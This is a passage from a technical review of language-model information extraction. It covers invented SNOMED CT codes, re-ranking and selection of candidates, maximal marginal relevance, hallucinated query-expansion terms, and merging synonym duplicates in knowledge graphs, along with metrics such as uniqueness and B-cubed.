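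Each model invented a larger share of all its codes when given the correct spans than in the mention setting, where it also had to find the terms. The instructions may be part of the reason. They required exactly one code per term and offered no way to decline, whereas in the mention setting a model could leave out a term it could not code. The gold list had a code for each of the 100 terms that most often led to invented codes in the correct-span setting, so a lack of valid codes was not the cause.

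These terms were mostly abbreviations for blood tests, such as MCV and RDW. Hospital notes mention such tests very often but rarely include their codes. This may explain why a concept's frequency in hospital notes hardly predicted invention (correlation −0.04), while Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi found that exposure to the identifier itself mattered a lot.

### Types of invented and unsuitable codes

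Most of the invented codes were malformed. A SNOMED CT code ends in a check digit, which is calculated from the other digits to reveal typing errors, and the models usually got it wrong. Without retrieval, 18.7% to 54.5% of distinct codes broke a formatting rule. Compared with the totals for invented codes, these figures suggest that at least 96% of the distinct invented codes were malformed in every setting. Born and colleagues put the share at about a third in their conclusion, which does not fit their tables.

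GPT-5.2 also returned codes from other vocabularies, especially LOINC, a system for laboratory tests. Even a correct LOINC code is useless in a field that requires SNOMED CT. For MCV, the model sometimes gave the correct LOINC code and sometimes one for tumour size.

Other codes were real but unsuitable, so checking the number's format would not catch them. About 4% to 5% of distinct codes were retired, but with retrieval the share was below 1%. The models also used codes from extensions of SNOMED CT maintained by particular countries or companies. When given the correct spans, Claude Opus 4.6 used codes from both Britain's National Health Service and the American company Kaiser Permanente.

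### Why a real code can still be wrong

Retrieval almost eliminated invented codes. GPT-5.2 produced none, and the two Claude models produced one each. They could still invent codes because they had to write out the chosen code. A program could have caught both by rejecting any code not among the five candidates.

But the candidates may not include the right concept, and a real code can describe the wrong thing. Amazon's coding service returned "Adverse reaction" where the gold list had "Adverse reaction to drug". Its F1 was 0.25% when only its first suggestion counted and 22.4% when any of the first five could match. A code can also match a word but not its meaning in the sentence. An automatic annotator assigned the code for hospital admission to "admitted" in the sentence "He admitted that he had lost 10 lbs".

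Compared with the mention setting, retrieval lowered F1 but raised character overlap. A possible reason is that overlap weights every concept equally, while a pooled F1 weights every mention equally. Suppose one common concept has 91 mentions and nine rare ones have one each. A model that codes the common concept perfectly and skips the others has an F1 of 0.95 and a mean overlap of 10%. A model that codes only the nine rare ones has an F1 of 0.17 and a mean overlap of 90%. Retrieval could plausibly help with rare concepts, whose codes seldom appear in training data, and do badly on common abbreviations, which look nothing like the full names.

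The F1 scores may also not be comparable, because Born and colleagues do not specify what counts as a match. GPT-5.2 had a recall of 45% in the mention setting, but when it received every correct span, it gave the right code for only 30% of them. It probably did not code more terms correctly when it also had to find them. The mention score may therefore count terms that the model found but coded wrongly, in which case retrieval did less harm than the drop in F1 suggests.

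Many of the wrong choices were close in meaning to the correct ones. Giving partial credit for similar concepts raised overlap in the retrieval setting from 12–15% to 41–45%. This credit may be generous, because the scoring and the choice of candidates both used embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) from the same developer.

Born and colleagues work for Emtelligent, which sells a rival coding system. They used the company's software to re-annotate the summaries, and Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 13% of the new annotations for removal. They acknowledge that this process biases the accuracy comparison in favour of their product, and they present its F1 of 90% as an upper bound. The bias does not affect the count of invented codes, which depends only on the official SNOMED CT release. All three language models now have successors, which may invent fewer codes.

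### Closed vocabularies

A model can still give answers outside a closed vocabulary (a fixed list of permitted answers) when told to stay within it. In *GraphMERT*, a helper model had to build the tails of triples using only the words and word pieces it was given. About 13% of its 1.76 million tails contained something else, and a program deleted those tails.

A safer design lets the language model name the concept and leaves the code to a program. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026), a benchmark of artificial patient records, discards every SNOMED CT code that the model proposes. It looks up the name in the official release in up to four steps, each applied only to names that the previous one could not place:

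1. Find an exact match among the official names and synonyms.
2. For diagnoses, convert the code from ICD-10-CM, another medical coding system, using an official conversion table.
3. Accept a nearly identical spelling.
4. Accept the concept closest in meaning, if it is similar enough.

This prevents invented codes, but the later steps can choose a wrong one. Stricter matching has the opposite weakness. To link a term to UMLS, *GraphMERT* first finds the ten concepts closest in meaning, then splits the names into overlapping groups of three letters and requires

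J = groups in both names ÷ groups in either name

to exceed 0.5. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" have no such group in common, so J is 0, and the link fails unless the vocabulary also lists "heart attack" as a name. *MTDiag* reports the same trade-off with UMLS's own search service, where exact matching missed too many terms and loose matching returned too many wrong ones.

A closed vocabulary also excludes correct items that are missing from it. Carta and colleagues criticize an earlier system that matched entities to DBpedia, a database derived from Wikipedia, because the system missed relevant entities that had no entry there.

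## What re-ranking adds, repeats and removes

In a two-step extractor, a generator first proposes more candidates than the final list should contain. A language model then scores, orders or selects from those candidates, which is called re-ranking. The design comes from search engines, where a fast program fetches perhaps 100 passages and a slower model moves the best ones to the top. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2023) used it for extraction in *Large Language Model Is Not a Good Few-shot Information Extractor*. A small trained model handled the easy cases and a language model re-ranked only the hard ones, which raised F1 by 2.4% on average.

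Proposing more candidates raises a generator's recall but lowers its precision. *ONE2SET + Large Language Model* (Shao and colleagues, 2024) reports that a keyphrase generator called SetTrans found 50.0% of the present keyphrases when it proposed five phrases per document and 76.3% when it proposed 40. Precision fell from 34.0% to 17.8%. The second step has to remove the wrong phrases without losing the right ones. If it only chooses among the candidates, it can't recover the 23.7% of present keyphrases that the generator missed even with 40 proposals.

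### Scores, orders and labels

In pointwise scoring, the model scores one candidate at a time. In pairwise comparison, it compares two at a time, and a program combines the results into a score for each candidate. In listwise ordering, it receives many candidates together and writes their numbers from best to worst. *RankLLM* (Sharifymoghaddam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents a software package that supports all three. In a fourth method, labelling, the model labels each candidate in the list "keep" or "discard".

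Scoring or ranking items does not remove any of them. If a model ranks the nine strings from the clinical note, "high cholesterol" is still among them, perhaps in last place, and a developer has to decide where to cut the list. The developer does not have to choose a cutoff if the model labels the strings instead, because the labels already include that decision.

A long list may not fit in one prompt, so listwise re-rankers often use a sliding window. By default, RankLLM orders the last 20 of 100 candidates, then moves the window up ten places and orders the 20 there, repeating this until it reaches the top. Two names for one disease may therefore never appear in the same window.

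### What the output format allows

The format of the second step's answer determines which new errors it can cause.

| What the model writes | Can add an item | Can repeat one | Can omit one by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chosen items as free text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Candidate numbers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Candidate numbers, with decoding limited to unused ones | No | No | No |
| One label per candidate | No | No | Only if a label is wrong or missing |

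When a re-ranker copies free text, it could change "heart attack" to "cardiovascular disease". Giving it a short list of candidates does not prevent additions. In the SNOMED CT study, two models each invented a code instead of choosing one of the five they were given.

The second row assumes that a program accepts only valid numbers. *ListT5* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5 put text such as "No relevant passage found" among the numbers in 3 of 818 responses. *Rationale-Augmented Retrieval with Constrained LLM Re-Ranking for Task Discovery* (Wei, 2025) requires both the candidate's number and its exact name, and a program drops any entry where the two do not match. This would catch "cardiovascular disease" written beside the number for "heart attack", but it would also lose "heart attack". Taking the name from the numbered list instead would keep "heart attack".

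Wei's system helps staff find the right page in administrative software. Adding the language model raised the share of queries with a correct page in the top five from 90% to 94%. With roughly 16 test queries, that difference is less than one query.

Repeats and omissions are common in some models and almost absent in others. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues counted faulty responses in listwise ordering:

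| Model | Valid | Repeated number | Missing number | Wrong format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RankZephyr, trained for re-ranking | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 96.6% | 0.4% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.2% | 26.4% | 0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o mini, RankGPT prompt | 63.4% | 0.1% | 28.2% | 8.3% |
| GPT-4o mini, APEER prompt | 22.8% | 1.1% | 75.7% | 0.4% |

All of these models are old, so their rates are weak evidence about current ones. The differences are still informative, because the same model's rate of missing numbers went from 28.2% to 75.7% with a different prompt. *RankVicuna* (2023) described repetition as rare for two OpenAI models, but it is not rare for Qwen.

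RankLLM repairs these responses by keeping the first copy of a repeated number and adding missing numbers at the end in their original order. After the repair, the two GPT-4o mini prompts had average ranking scores of 0.61 and 0.60 out of 1 over five test sets, although one had produced more than twice as many faulty responses. The repair suits search, where users rarely look past the first results. In an extractor, a candidate at the end of the list is likely to fall below the cutoff, so a correct item could be lost because the model left out its number.

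*Likert or Not* (2025) observed that pointwise scoring causes fewer such errors because each response is a single number. The paper's software gives a candidate a score of zero if three retries fail. In an extractor, this would also delete the item for a reason unrelated to the document.

Models make more errors when ordering longer lists. In *VLM-as-a-Judge for Person Re-Identification* (2026), Qwen3.6-27B ordered photographs of people. With fewer than 16 candidates, less than 1% of its first responses were invalid, but the rate rose steeply from 16 candidates upwards. A correction prompt repaired most of the invalid responses, leaving at most 2.6% invalid, but it required extra calls for up to a third of queries.

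Limiting the decoder to unused candidates removes the problem. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Passage Embeddings for Efficient Listwise Reranking with Large Language Models*, represent each passage by a single vector e. At each step, the model produces a vector h, and the program picks

next candidate = the unused candidate with the highest h · e

and removes it from the options. With three candidates, if the first pick is number 2, only 1 and 3 remain. After as many steps as there are candidates, each has appeared exactly once. On 100 passages, the ranking score was less than 2% lower than with full passages as input, and the response came 4.5 times faster, partly because the vectors replace long texts. *DiffuRank* (2026) obtains a list without duplicates from a model that fills several positions at once, by accepting the most probable pairs of candidate and position and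 using each candidate only once.

The drawback of this guarantee for extraction is that the model has to rank every candidate, so it can't indicate that none of them is right. A developer still needs a cutoff, a label or a permitted way to stop.

Listwise models also tend to favour candidates near the start of the input, according to Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026) in *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias*. Shuffling the input lowered RankZephyr's average score on ten datasets from 51.1 to 49.8. Their own model, trained with each passage in many different positions, fell only from 52.4 to 52.0. They also note that adding missing numbers in their original order can reinforce the bias. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026) says that a re-ranker can get better at putting relevant items first and still order the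 same candidates differently when their input order changes.

### Why synonyms stay together

A relevance score measures how well a candidate fits the document, and two names for the same thing fit about equally well. Suppose "type 2 diabetes" scores 0.91, "T2DM" 0.89 and "asthma" 0.70. A cutoff of 0.90 removes both "T2DM" and "asthma", and any cutoff low enough to keep "asthma" keeps both names for diabetes. Ordering by relevance has the same problem because it puts the two names next to each other.

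Shao and colleagues illustrate this with the candidates "safe problem" and "safe hazard", which a scorer tends to keep or reject together. Their remedy is to label candidates in sequence. A fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B model reads the document and the numbered candidates, then writes T for each one it keeps and F for each one it discards. The probability of each label is

p(labelᵢ | document, all candidates, label₁, …, labelᵢ₋₁)

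so the model can reject "safe hazard" because it has already kept "safe problem". A pointwise score depends only on the document and the candidate itself, so it can't take the earlier choice into account.

Shao and colleagues shuffled the candidates during training so that the model would not learn that early ones are usually right. In use, they sorted the candidates by the generator's confidence, so that the model considered the most likely ones first. They also gave T and F labels equal total weight in training. Otherwise, if 5 of 50 candidates were correct, F labels would supply 90% of the training signal, and the model would learn to discard too many candidates.

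They then changed one part of the system at a time. These are F1 scores on documents from the same collection as the training data (KP20k) and from four other collections:

| Version | Present, KP20k | Absent, KP20k | Present, others | Absent, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.453 | 0.112 | 0.431 | 0.093 |
| Writes the kept phrases as text | 0.441 | 0.089 | 0.382 | 0.062 |
| Random order in training and use | 0.442 | 0.102 | 0.416 | 0.083 |
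| Fixed order in training, random in use | 0.264 | 0.060 | 0.243 | 0.048 |
| Unequal weight of T and F | 0.435 | 0.096 | 0.412 | 0.062 |

Having the model write the kept phrases as text hurt performance more on unfamiliar collections. Shao and colleagues attribute this to the much larger number of possible outputs. An F1 score can't show whether the model also wrote phrases that were never candidates. The fixed-order result shows that a model can learn positions instead of meanings. However, no test used a fixed order in both training and use, so it remains unclear whether training on randomly ordered candidates helps when the candidates are always sorted in use.

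The evidence that labelling removes synonyms is weaker than the example suggests. Shao and colleagues measured how many words the phrases repeated and how similar their embeddings were:

| List | Repeated words | Similarity of meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Generator's candidates | 0.406 | 0.198 |
| After scoring by a small model | 0.330 | 0.155 |
| After scoring by LLaMA-2-7B | 0.247 | 0.149 |
| After labelling by LLaMA-2-7B | 0.222 | 0.147 |
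| Gold list | 0.072 | 0.132 |

Scoring with the larger model already achieved 86% of the total reduction in repeated words, and scoring and labelling hardly differed on similarity of meaning. Some of the reduction may also be due to shorter lists, which have less room for repetition. Even after labelling, the output repeated about three times as many words as the gold list. Labelling improved on scoring more for absent keyphrases than for present ones. With much the same generator, F1 on absent keyphrases was 0.089 with scoring by LLaMA-2-7B and 0.105 with labelling, while F1 on present keyphrases was 0.441 and 0.446.

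GPT-4, given a few examples and the same candidates, did worse than the fine-tuned selector on most collections. On 100 KP20k documents, its F1 for present keyphrases was 0.309, compared with 0.424 for the selector. But on the Inspec collection, GPT-4 scored 0.435 and the selector scored 0.327. GPT-4's score rose to 0.513 when it wrote its own keyphrases without the generator. The fine-tuned model probably learned some habits of the KP20k annotators that do not apply to Inspec. *An Analysis of Datasets, Metrics and Models in Keyphrase Generation* adds that language models may have seen widely used test documents during training, which would inflate their scores.

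### Maximal marginal relevance

An older method subtracts the overlap with items already chosen. Maximal marginal relevance (MMR) builds the list one item at a time, each time picking the candidate c with the highest value of

λ × sim(c, document) − (1 − λ) × (highest sim(c, s) for any s already chosen)

where sim is a measure of similarity and λ is between 0 and 1. A λ of 1 gives a plain relevance ranking, and a λ of 0 considers only how different the items are. Suppose λ is 0.7 and "type 2 diabetes" is already in the list of a patient who also had gestational diabetes, a separate condition, during a past pregnancy. With hypothetical similarities, the next pick is asthma:

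| Candidate | Similarity to document | Similarity to "type 2 diabetes" | MMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2DM | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.616 − 0.285 = 0.331 |
| gestational diabetes | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.588 − 0.255 = 0.333 |
| asthma | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.420 − 0.060 = 0.360 |

The formula moves the synonym down, but it also moves a different disease down almost as far. This is acceptable when choosing five keyphrases to cover a document's main ideas, but risky when compiling a complete list of conditions, because two similar diseases can both be correct. For such a list, it is safer to merge names only when they refer to the same condition.

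*Simple Unsupervised Keyphrase Extraction using Sentence Embeddings* (Bennani-Smires, Musat and colleagues, 2018) adapted MMR to keyphrases. For one abstract, five of the ten phrases chosen by plain ranking covered just two ideas, with near-repeats such as "molecular equivalence numbers" and "molecular equivalence indices". MMR with λ at 0.5 reduced this repetition but lowered F1 for lists of ten from 37.1% to 32.2% on scientific abstracts and from 31.9% to 20.5% on news articles. However, people largely preferred the MMR lists in 214 votes on 40 documents.

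Bennani-Smires and colleagues suspect that F1 fell because of exact matching, which can give a list a higher score for including several versions of one phrase, as in the clinical note. This probably doesn't explain the whole drop on news articles, where F1 fell by more than a third. MMR presumably moved some correct phrases down, and voters may have preferred a varied list without checking each phrase.

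### Redundancy differs between models

Re-rankers usually receive different candidates, which makes them hard to compare. *Diagnosing LLM Reranker Behavior Under Fixed Evidence Pools* (Arat and Sefer, 2026) gave three language models the same 345 groups of eight related news articles and asked them to order each group by relevance alone. It then measured how similar the top articles were to each other in meaning. A positive number below means the model's picks were more alike than the comparison method's.

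| Model | Top 3, against MMR | Top 5, against MMR | Top 5, against random picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.006 | −0.019 | +0.070 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.023 | +0.003 | +0.091 |
| GPT-5-mini | +0.044 | +0.033 | +0.121 |

GPT-5-mini chose more repetitive articles than MMR, while Llama's top five were slightly more varied than MMR's. All three chose more repetitive articles than random selection would, as expected if relevant articles resemble each other. Llama's variety may not be a strength, because choosing less relevant articles can also reduce overlap. Its top three articles covered 9.1 percentage points fewer of the query's words than MMR's, while GPT-5-mini's covered 5.0 points fewer.

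News articles are much longer than extracted items, so these differences may not be the same size for lists of diseases or keyphrases. But the experiment shows that asking for relevance does not reliably prevent repetition in a list, and that the amount of repetition can depend on the model.

### Search terms that no relevant document supports

Query expansion is a related task in which a model adds terms to a search query so that it matches more documents. Jaiswal, Uprety and Tiwari (2026), in *Tracing and Taming Hallucinated Terms via Subsequence-Association Filtering and Breadth-Aware Selection*, measure how many of these terms are unsupported:

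hallucinated expansion term rate = added terms that no relevant document supports ÷ all added terms

Their method, SAFE-QE, generates terms several times and gives each a score of

g − λ × r × (1 − g) + μ × f

g is the term's support in the documents that a first search retrieves, r is the share of altered queries that still produce the term, and f is the share of repeated runs that contain it. The middle part of the formula penalizes terms that the model produces regardless of the query and that the documents do not support. With λ = 1 and μ = 0, a term with r = 0.9 scores 0.81 if g = 0.9 and −0.71 if g = 0.1. The program also excludes terms with little support, picks terms that together cover many of the retrieved documents, and drops terms that appear in few runs.

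| Method | Terms added per query | Unsupported share | Unsupported terms per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyDE | 87.2 | 66.3% | 57.5 |
| Query2doc | 43.0 | 65.6% | 27.8 |
| CSQE | 14.8 | 53.1% | 7.9 |
| MILL | 13.8 | 54.6% | 7.5 |
| SAFE-QE | 10.3 | 46.5% | 4.8 |

Jaiswal and colleagues give the last figure as 4.3 in their text and 4.8 in their table. SAFE-QE reduced unsupported terms mostly by adding fewer terms. It added about a quarter as many as Query2doc, but the unsupported share fell only from 65.6% to 46.5%. With one search program, SPLADE, its unsupported share was higher than Query2doc's on four of six collections. These shares may be too high for every method, because they are based only on documents that people had judged relevant.

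The filtering had little effect on search quality. On four collections combined, SAFE-QE scored 0.404 and searching without any added terms scored 0.410, a difference that could be due to chance. Removing unsupported terms did no clear harm, but the added terms had brought no clear benefit there either. Jaiswal and colleagues did not test the parts of the method separately, so it isn't known whether the penalty on r adds anything to the minimum for g.

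### Checking candidates against a definition

Some second steps target out-of-scope items by testing whether each candidate belongs to the requested category. In *Using an LLM to Tackle Difficult Cases in NER for Nepali Tweets* (2026), a model receives each name it has found, the tweet and the definition of the entity type, and a program removes the name if the model answers "no".

*RATE* (Mirhosseini, Aftab and Sheikh, 2025) uses a longer version to list the technologies in research papers on brain–computer interfaces and virtual reality. DeepSeek-V3 first extracts every phrase that even remotely suggests a technology. A program then looks for each phrase in the text, and a second call to DeepSeek-V3 compares the phrase with four published definitions of "technology". The phrase stays if the model answers yes with a confidence above 6 out of 10.

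On 70 papers, RATE had a precision of 94.3% and a recall of 88.5%. BERT, a smaller trained model, had a similar recall of 85.5% but a precision of only 39.2%. Mirhosseini and colleagues credit the definitions with much of the gain in precision, but they give no scores for the list before that step, so some of the gain could come from the better first extraction. The experts also saw RATE's output while counting the errors, which may have made them more lenient.

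The text check can also pass a phrase that is missing from the paper if the first call gave it a confidence above 0.95, so an invented phrase may reach the final step. The definitions are broad enough that "motor imagery", which means imagining a movement, counts as one of the most frequent technologies in the collection. The gold list followed the same definitions, so a high score means the output agrees with them, but they may not suit every user.

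### Measuring the second step alone

Few studies score an extracted list immediately before and after a second step, and none of those described here counted how many general terms the second step added. The clearest comparison comes from *MEvince* (2026), which identifies attack techniques in malware reports. It switched the final verification on or off while keeping the evidence, the candidates and the first model's decisions the same. Verification removed 25 false positives and 3 correct items, so about 89% of what it removed was wrong. Most of the false positives remained, and precision rose from 0.366 to 0.384 and F1 from 0.306 to 0.310. In one case, the first model had accepted a technique for sending stolen data over an alternative protocol, although the report mentioned the theft but no protocol. The verifier rejected the technique because the candidate search had found it only as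 a low-scoring alternative and had matched none of its expected concepts.

*Noise or Nuance* (2025) compared several filters for triples. All of them raised precision, and all but one lowered recall. The strictest filter, which turned each triple into a sentence and then compared the meanings, had the lowest recall, possibly because an error in the first of its two model calls carried over into the second. The filter that did not lower recall was a consensus filter, in which a language model consolidated the candidate triples. *Noise or Nuance* suggests that the model may have introduced new triples while consolidating. The model may instead have removed only wrong ones. A developer can check by saving the lists from before and after consolidation, since any triple that appears only in the second list was introduced by the model.

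## Synonym duplicates and how they are merged

To find synonym duplicates such as "T2DM" and "type 2 diabetes", a program has to compare the names in a list with each other. It can then merge them by canonicalization, which maps all names of one thing to a single chosen name. Canonicalization can fail by over-merging, which puts different things under one name, or by under-merging, which leaves one thing with several names.

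### Where the variants come from

Some variants differ only in form. *Less is More* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows several variants of "LLMs" in one knowledge graph, a network of triples in which each entity is a node. These include "LLM", "llms", "Large Language Models" and the Spanish "modelos de lenguaje grandes". Other variants are paraphrases, such as "tertiary student" for "university student". Relations also vary. For example, "directed" and "was directed by" express the same relation in opposite directions.

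Long documents add more variants because many systems split them into chunks and run the model on each chunk separately. The model may then output "heart attack" for page 3 and "myocardial infarction" for page 40. Extracting from many documents adds even more variants, since authors prefer different terms.

Duplicates can also arise when a system processes names in parallel for speed. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) describes how a system that handles "Munich" and "Munich, Germany" at the same moment can add both as new entities, because neither is in the database yet. In the paper's small test on ancient Babylon, 883 entities had 4,670 names between them, an average of more than five each.

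Duplicates affect precision and F1, and they also split information about one concept across different names. If half of a hospital's records use "T2DM" and the other half "type 2 diabetes", a search for either name finds only half of the patients.

### Canonicalization step by step

A full procedure has six steps, though many systems leave some out.

1. **Normalize the strings.** A program removes differences in capitals, spacing and punctuation. Mo, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *KGGen*, convert every name to lower case. This is cheap, but it can also merge "AIDS" with "aids".
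2. **Look up known aliases.** A medical vocabulary may already list "T2DM" as a name for type 2 diabetes. A system can also reuse its own decisions. Hu and colleagues do so once the same relation and label have occurred together more than 50 times and have always meant the same entity. All 100 reused decisions that they checked were correct.
3. **Group similar names.** A program converts each name into an embedding and groups the names whose embeddings are close. Extra information helps, because names are short. Carta and colleagues compared the spelling of the names, their types and their descriptions. *Large Language Models Enable Few-Shot Clustering* (2023) got its best results when a language model added text to each item before the grouping.
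4. **Let a model decide within each group.** The model can merge all of the names, some of them or none. In *Traceable Context-Enriched Knowledge Graph Generation with Induced Schemas* (2026), it can only choose from a fixed set of actions, such as merging two names or rewording a description to prevent a wrong merge. A program checks each action and logs whether it was applied or rejected.
5. **Choose one name.** Zheng and colleagues pick a name from the group at random, while Mo and colleagues have the model write a label. A newly written label could be more general than any name in the documents, so copying an existing name is safer.
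6. **Keep the other names as aliases.** The next time "T2DM" appears, the program finds it in step 2.

The fourth step matters because similar names often mean different things. *Reasoning-Enhanced Healthcare Predictions with Knowledge Graph Community Retrieval* (2024) has no such step and merges all names within a certain distance of each other. It sets this distance using the silhouette score, which is high when items are close to their own group and far from other groups. A group that wrongly merges "type 1 diabetes" and "type 2 diabetes" could still score high because the two names are so close together.

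Archiwaranguprok, Poonsiriwong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Atlas of Human-AI Interaction* that any threshold high enough to separate different concepts would also separate some genuine variants. They therefore set a low threshold, 0.5, and use a model to identify the genuine variants.

### KGGen and the cluster-then-judge designs

The first version of KGGen, from February 2025, used GPT-4o, rather than similarity, to group names. The model received the whole list of entities and proposed one cluster of names with the same meaning. A second call accepted or rejected the cluster. The model labelled each accepted cluster, and the program removed its members from the list. The process repeated until a set number of attempts had failed. The model then checked in batches whether any leftover names belonged in an existing cluster, and another call checked each addition.

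This design lets the model match any two names, however different their spellings or embeddings. But the whole list has to fit in the prompt, and each pass produces only one cluster, so a list with 1,000 duplicated entities needs at least 1,000 passes. Early mistakes also tend to last, because no step removes a name from a cluster.

Mo and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs still have both over-merged and under-merged entities. Even one of their examples of a good merge is debatable, because it treats "vulnerabilities", "vulnerable" and "weaknesses" as equivalent. That may be fine for a general essay, but in computer security a weakness is a type of flaw and a vulnerability is a specific instance of one.

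In a cluster-then-judge design, embeddings determine which names the language model compares. KGGen later moved to this design, according to *SocraticKG* (Choi, Jeon and colleagues, 2026). A program divides the names into groups of manageable size and finds the closest candidates for each name by meaning and shared words. A language model then decides which candidates are true synonyms.

This works for much longer lists, but the model never compares two names that are in different groups. It could miss that "MI" and "heart attack" are synonyms, for example, because they share no words and an embedding might place "MI" nearer to Michigan. Repeating the process can recover some of these pairs. *AutoOntic* (Chepurova, Bulatov and colleagues, 2026) recalculates the embeddings and groups after each round of merging, for up to five rounds.

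Archiwaranguprok and colleagues process names in waves rather than fixed groups, starting with the most frequent names. They show the model each name beside up to eight similar entities already in the database, and the model either matches the name to one of them or adds it as a new entity. Two new names for the same thing can still be added as separate entities in the same wave, so a further pass compares that wave's new entities with each other.

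### One string for several things

Clustering can merge different strings, but it can't separate two things that have the same name. Hu and colleagues built GPTKB 2.0, a database of 38.4 million triples, to handle both synonyms and shared names. The triples come from asking GPT-5.1 for facts rather than from documents, but the naming problem is the same. If each string counts as one entity, "Munich" covers both the city and a 2005 film, while "Île-de-France" and "Île-de-France region" become two places.

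GPTKB 2.0 gives each entity an identifier and a one-sentence description. When GPT-5.1 returns the triple (Mathieu Amalric, notable work, Munich), GPT-5-mini receives it with the five existing entities whose labels are most similar to "Munich". It picks one of them, "none" or "unsure". The city is the wrong match here because the triple is about an actor's work. If the answer is "none", GPT-5.1 writes a description, and a second round compares it with the descriptions of entities that have exactly the same label. This round is for labels like "Faculty of Law", which 309 different entities share.

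The system reduced 2,316,275 labels to 1,592,185 entities, a net fall of about 724,000. In the final database, 131,990 entities share 41,275 labels, so splitting shared labels into separate entities added about 91,000 to the count. Merging must therefore have removed about 815,000 labels.

When Hu and colleagues counted every string as a separate entity, the Eurozone had 365 members. GPTKB 2.0 lists 30, and the true number is 21. The researchers attribute the remaining excess to the database not reliably distinguishing countries from their governments.

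### Measuring duplicates and merges

An early measure of duplication for language models is the uniqueness score, which Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *GENRES*. It converts each of n triples into a vector v and calculates

uniqueness = (number of ordered pairs i ≠ j with cos(vᵢ, vⱼ) < φ) ÷ (n × (n − 1))

where cos is the cosine similarity of two vectors and φ is a threshold, which they set to 0.95. The score is the share of pairs that are not near-copies of each other.

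Uniqueness has two weaknesses. The first is that even many duplicates make up only a small share of the pairs of entries in a long list. If a list contains 50 things under two names each, half of its 100 entries are surplus. But only 50 of the 4,950 pairs are duplicates, so uniqueness can be as high as 99%.

The opposite error is to count different facts as duplicates because they look alike. On a collection about chemicals and diseases, the human reference list scored 33.4%, while GPT-3.5's unrestricted extraction scored 89.6%. The annotators are unlikely to have repeated themselves that often, and their triples probably had similar vectors because many shared a relation and a chemical. The score is therefore most useful for comparing lists of similar length and type from the same documents.

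To measure whether merges are correct, people first have to decide which names belong together. Pairwise scores then count pairs of names:

pairwise precision = correctly merged pairs ÷ all merged pairs

pairwise recall = correctly merged pairs ÷ all pairs that belong together

B-cubed instead computes precision and recall for each name. A name's precision is the share of names in its group, including itself, that mean the same thing as it does. Its recall is the share of all names for that thing that are in its group. The final scores are averages over all names.

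In this hypothetical example, a program has wrongly merged type 1 diabetes with type 2 and has failed to merge the two names for a heart attack:

| Name | Group | B-cubed precision | B-cubed recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| type 2 diabetes | 1 | 3/4 | 3/3 |
| T2DM | 1 | 3/4 | 3/3 |
| adult-onset diabetes | 1 | 3/4 | 3/3 |
| type 1 diabetes | 1 | 1/4 | 1/1 |
| heart attack | 2 | 1/1 | 1/2 |
| myocardial infarction | 3 | 1/1 | 1/2 |
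| asthma | 4 | 1/1 | 1/1 |
| Average | | 79% | 86% |

Group 1 contains six pairs, of which three are correct, so pairwise precision is 50%. The program merged three of the four pairs that belong together, so pairwise recall is 75%. It returned four groups, which matches the true number of conditions because its two errors cancel out.

B-cubed is more lenient here because it gives credit for names that need no merging, such as "asthma", while pairwise scores ignore them. A program that merges nothing has a B-cubed precision of 100% and a recall of 4/7, which gives an F1 of 73%. The program in the example has an F1 of 82%. If most names in a list have no duplicates, a program that merges nothing can score close to 100%, so B-cubed results should be reported with that baseline.

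### What a shorter list can hide

Many projects report only how much merging shortened their list. *Seeing the Forest Through the Trees* (McGreivy, Delaney and colleagues, 2025) built a knowledge graph from 837 papers by LHCb, a particle-physics experiment at CERN. A program grouped entities by name and description, and GPT-5 nano selected which to merge.

| Entity type | Before | After | Reduction |
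|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis methods | 6,792 | 1,786 | 74% |
| Sources of uncertainty | 7,167 | 2,895 | 60% |
| Measured quantities | 2,166 | 2,028 | 6.4% |
| Particle decays | 1,595 | 1,495 | 6.3% |

The 74% reduction could mean that physicists describe the same methods in many ways, or that the model merged methods that differ in important details. McGreivy and colleagues told the model to separate related concepts, such as tracking efficiency in two parts of the detector. But they don't report how accurately the model merged items, so the table doesn't show which explanation is right.

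The judge may be unreliable. Hu and colleagues tested three models on 50 entities that belonged with an existing one and 50 that were new. GPT-5 nano got 92% of the first group right but only 80% of the second, while GPT-5-mini got 100% and 98%. The tasks differ, so the error rates may not apply to physics, but a model that often fails to recognize that an entity is new could merge entities that should stay separate.

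The small reductions may partly reflect the opposite error, in which duplicates are left unmerged. The merging process correctly combined 17 entries for a quantity called gamma, but it left separate four entries named "Delta m_s" that a plain string comparison would have merged. The stopping rule may be partly responsible, because the process typically ended when a round merged fewer than 10% of entities. If the rule applied to each type separately, measured quantities would have had only one round, since their total reduction was 6.4%.

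The *Atlas of Human-AI Interaction* organizes findings from 31,741 papers and has 126,240 entities. It groups 54 names under one kind of chatbot, including "llm-powered chatbot", "llm dialogue agent" and "llm-based copilot". Most of these look like synonyms, though some researchers would distinguish a copilot from a chatbot. The pipeline linked 99.8% of the relevant fields to an entity, but this figure doesn't measure accuracy, because a name that matches no existing entity becomes a new one. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues list an expert check of the mappings as future work.

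A missed merge can change the conclusions people draw from such a collection. The atlas ranks the relationships that studies report most often. "Transparency affects trust" comes first with 121 findings, while "perceived ease of use affects behavioral intention" has 106 and "perceived ease of use affects intention to use" has 88. If both phrases mean the intention to use a product, the combined relationship has 194 findings and should come first. But "behavioral intention" can also mean an intention to buy or recommend something, so someone would have to read the studies to decide whether to merge them.

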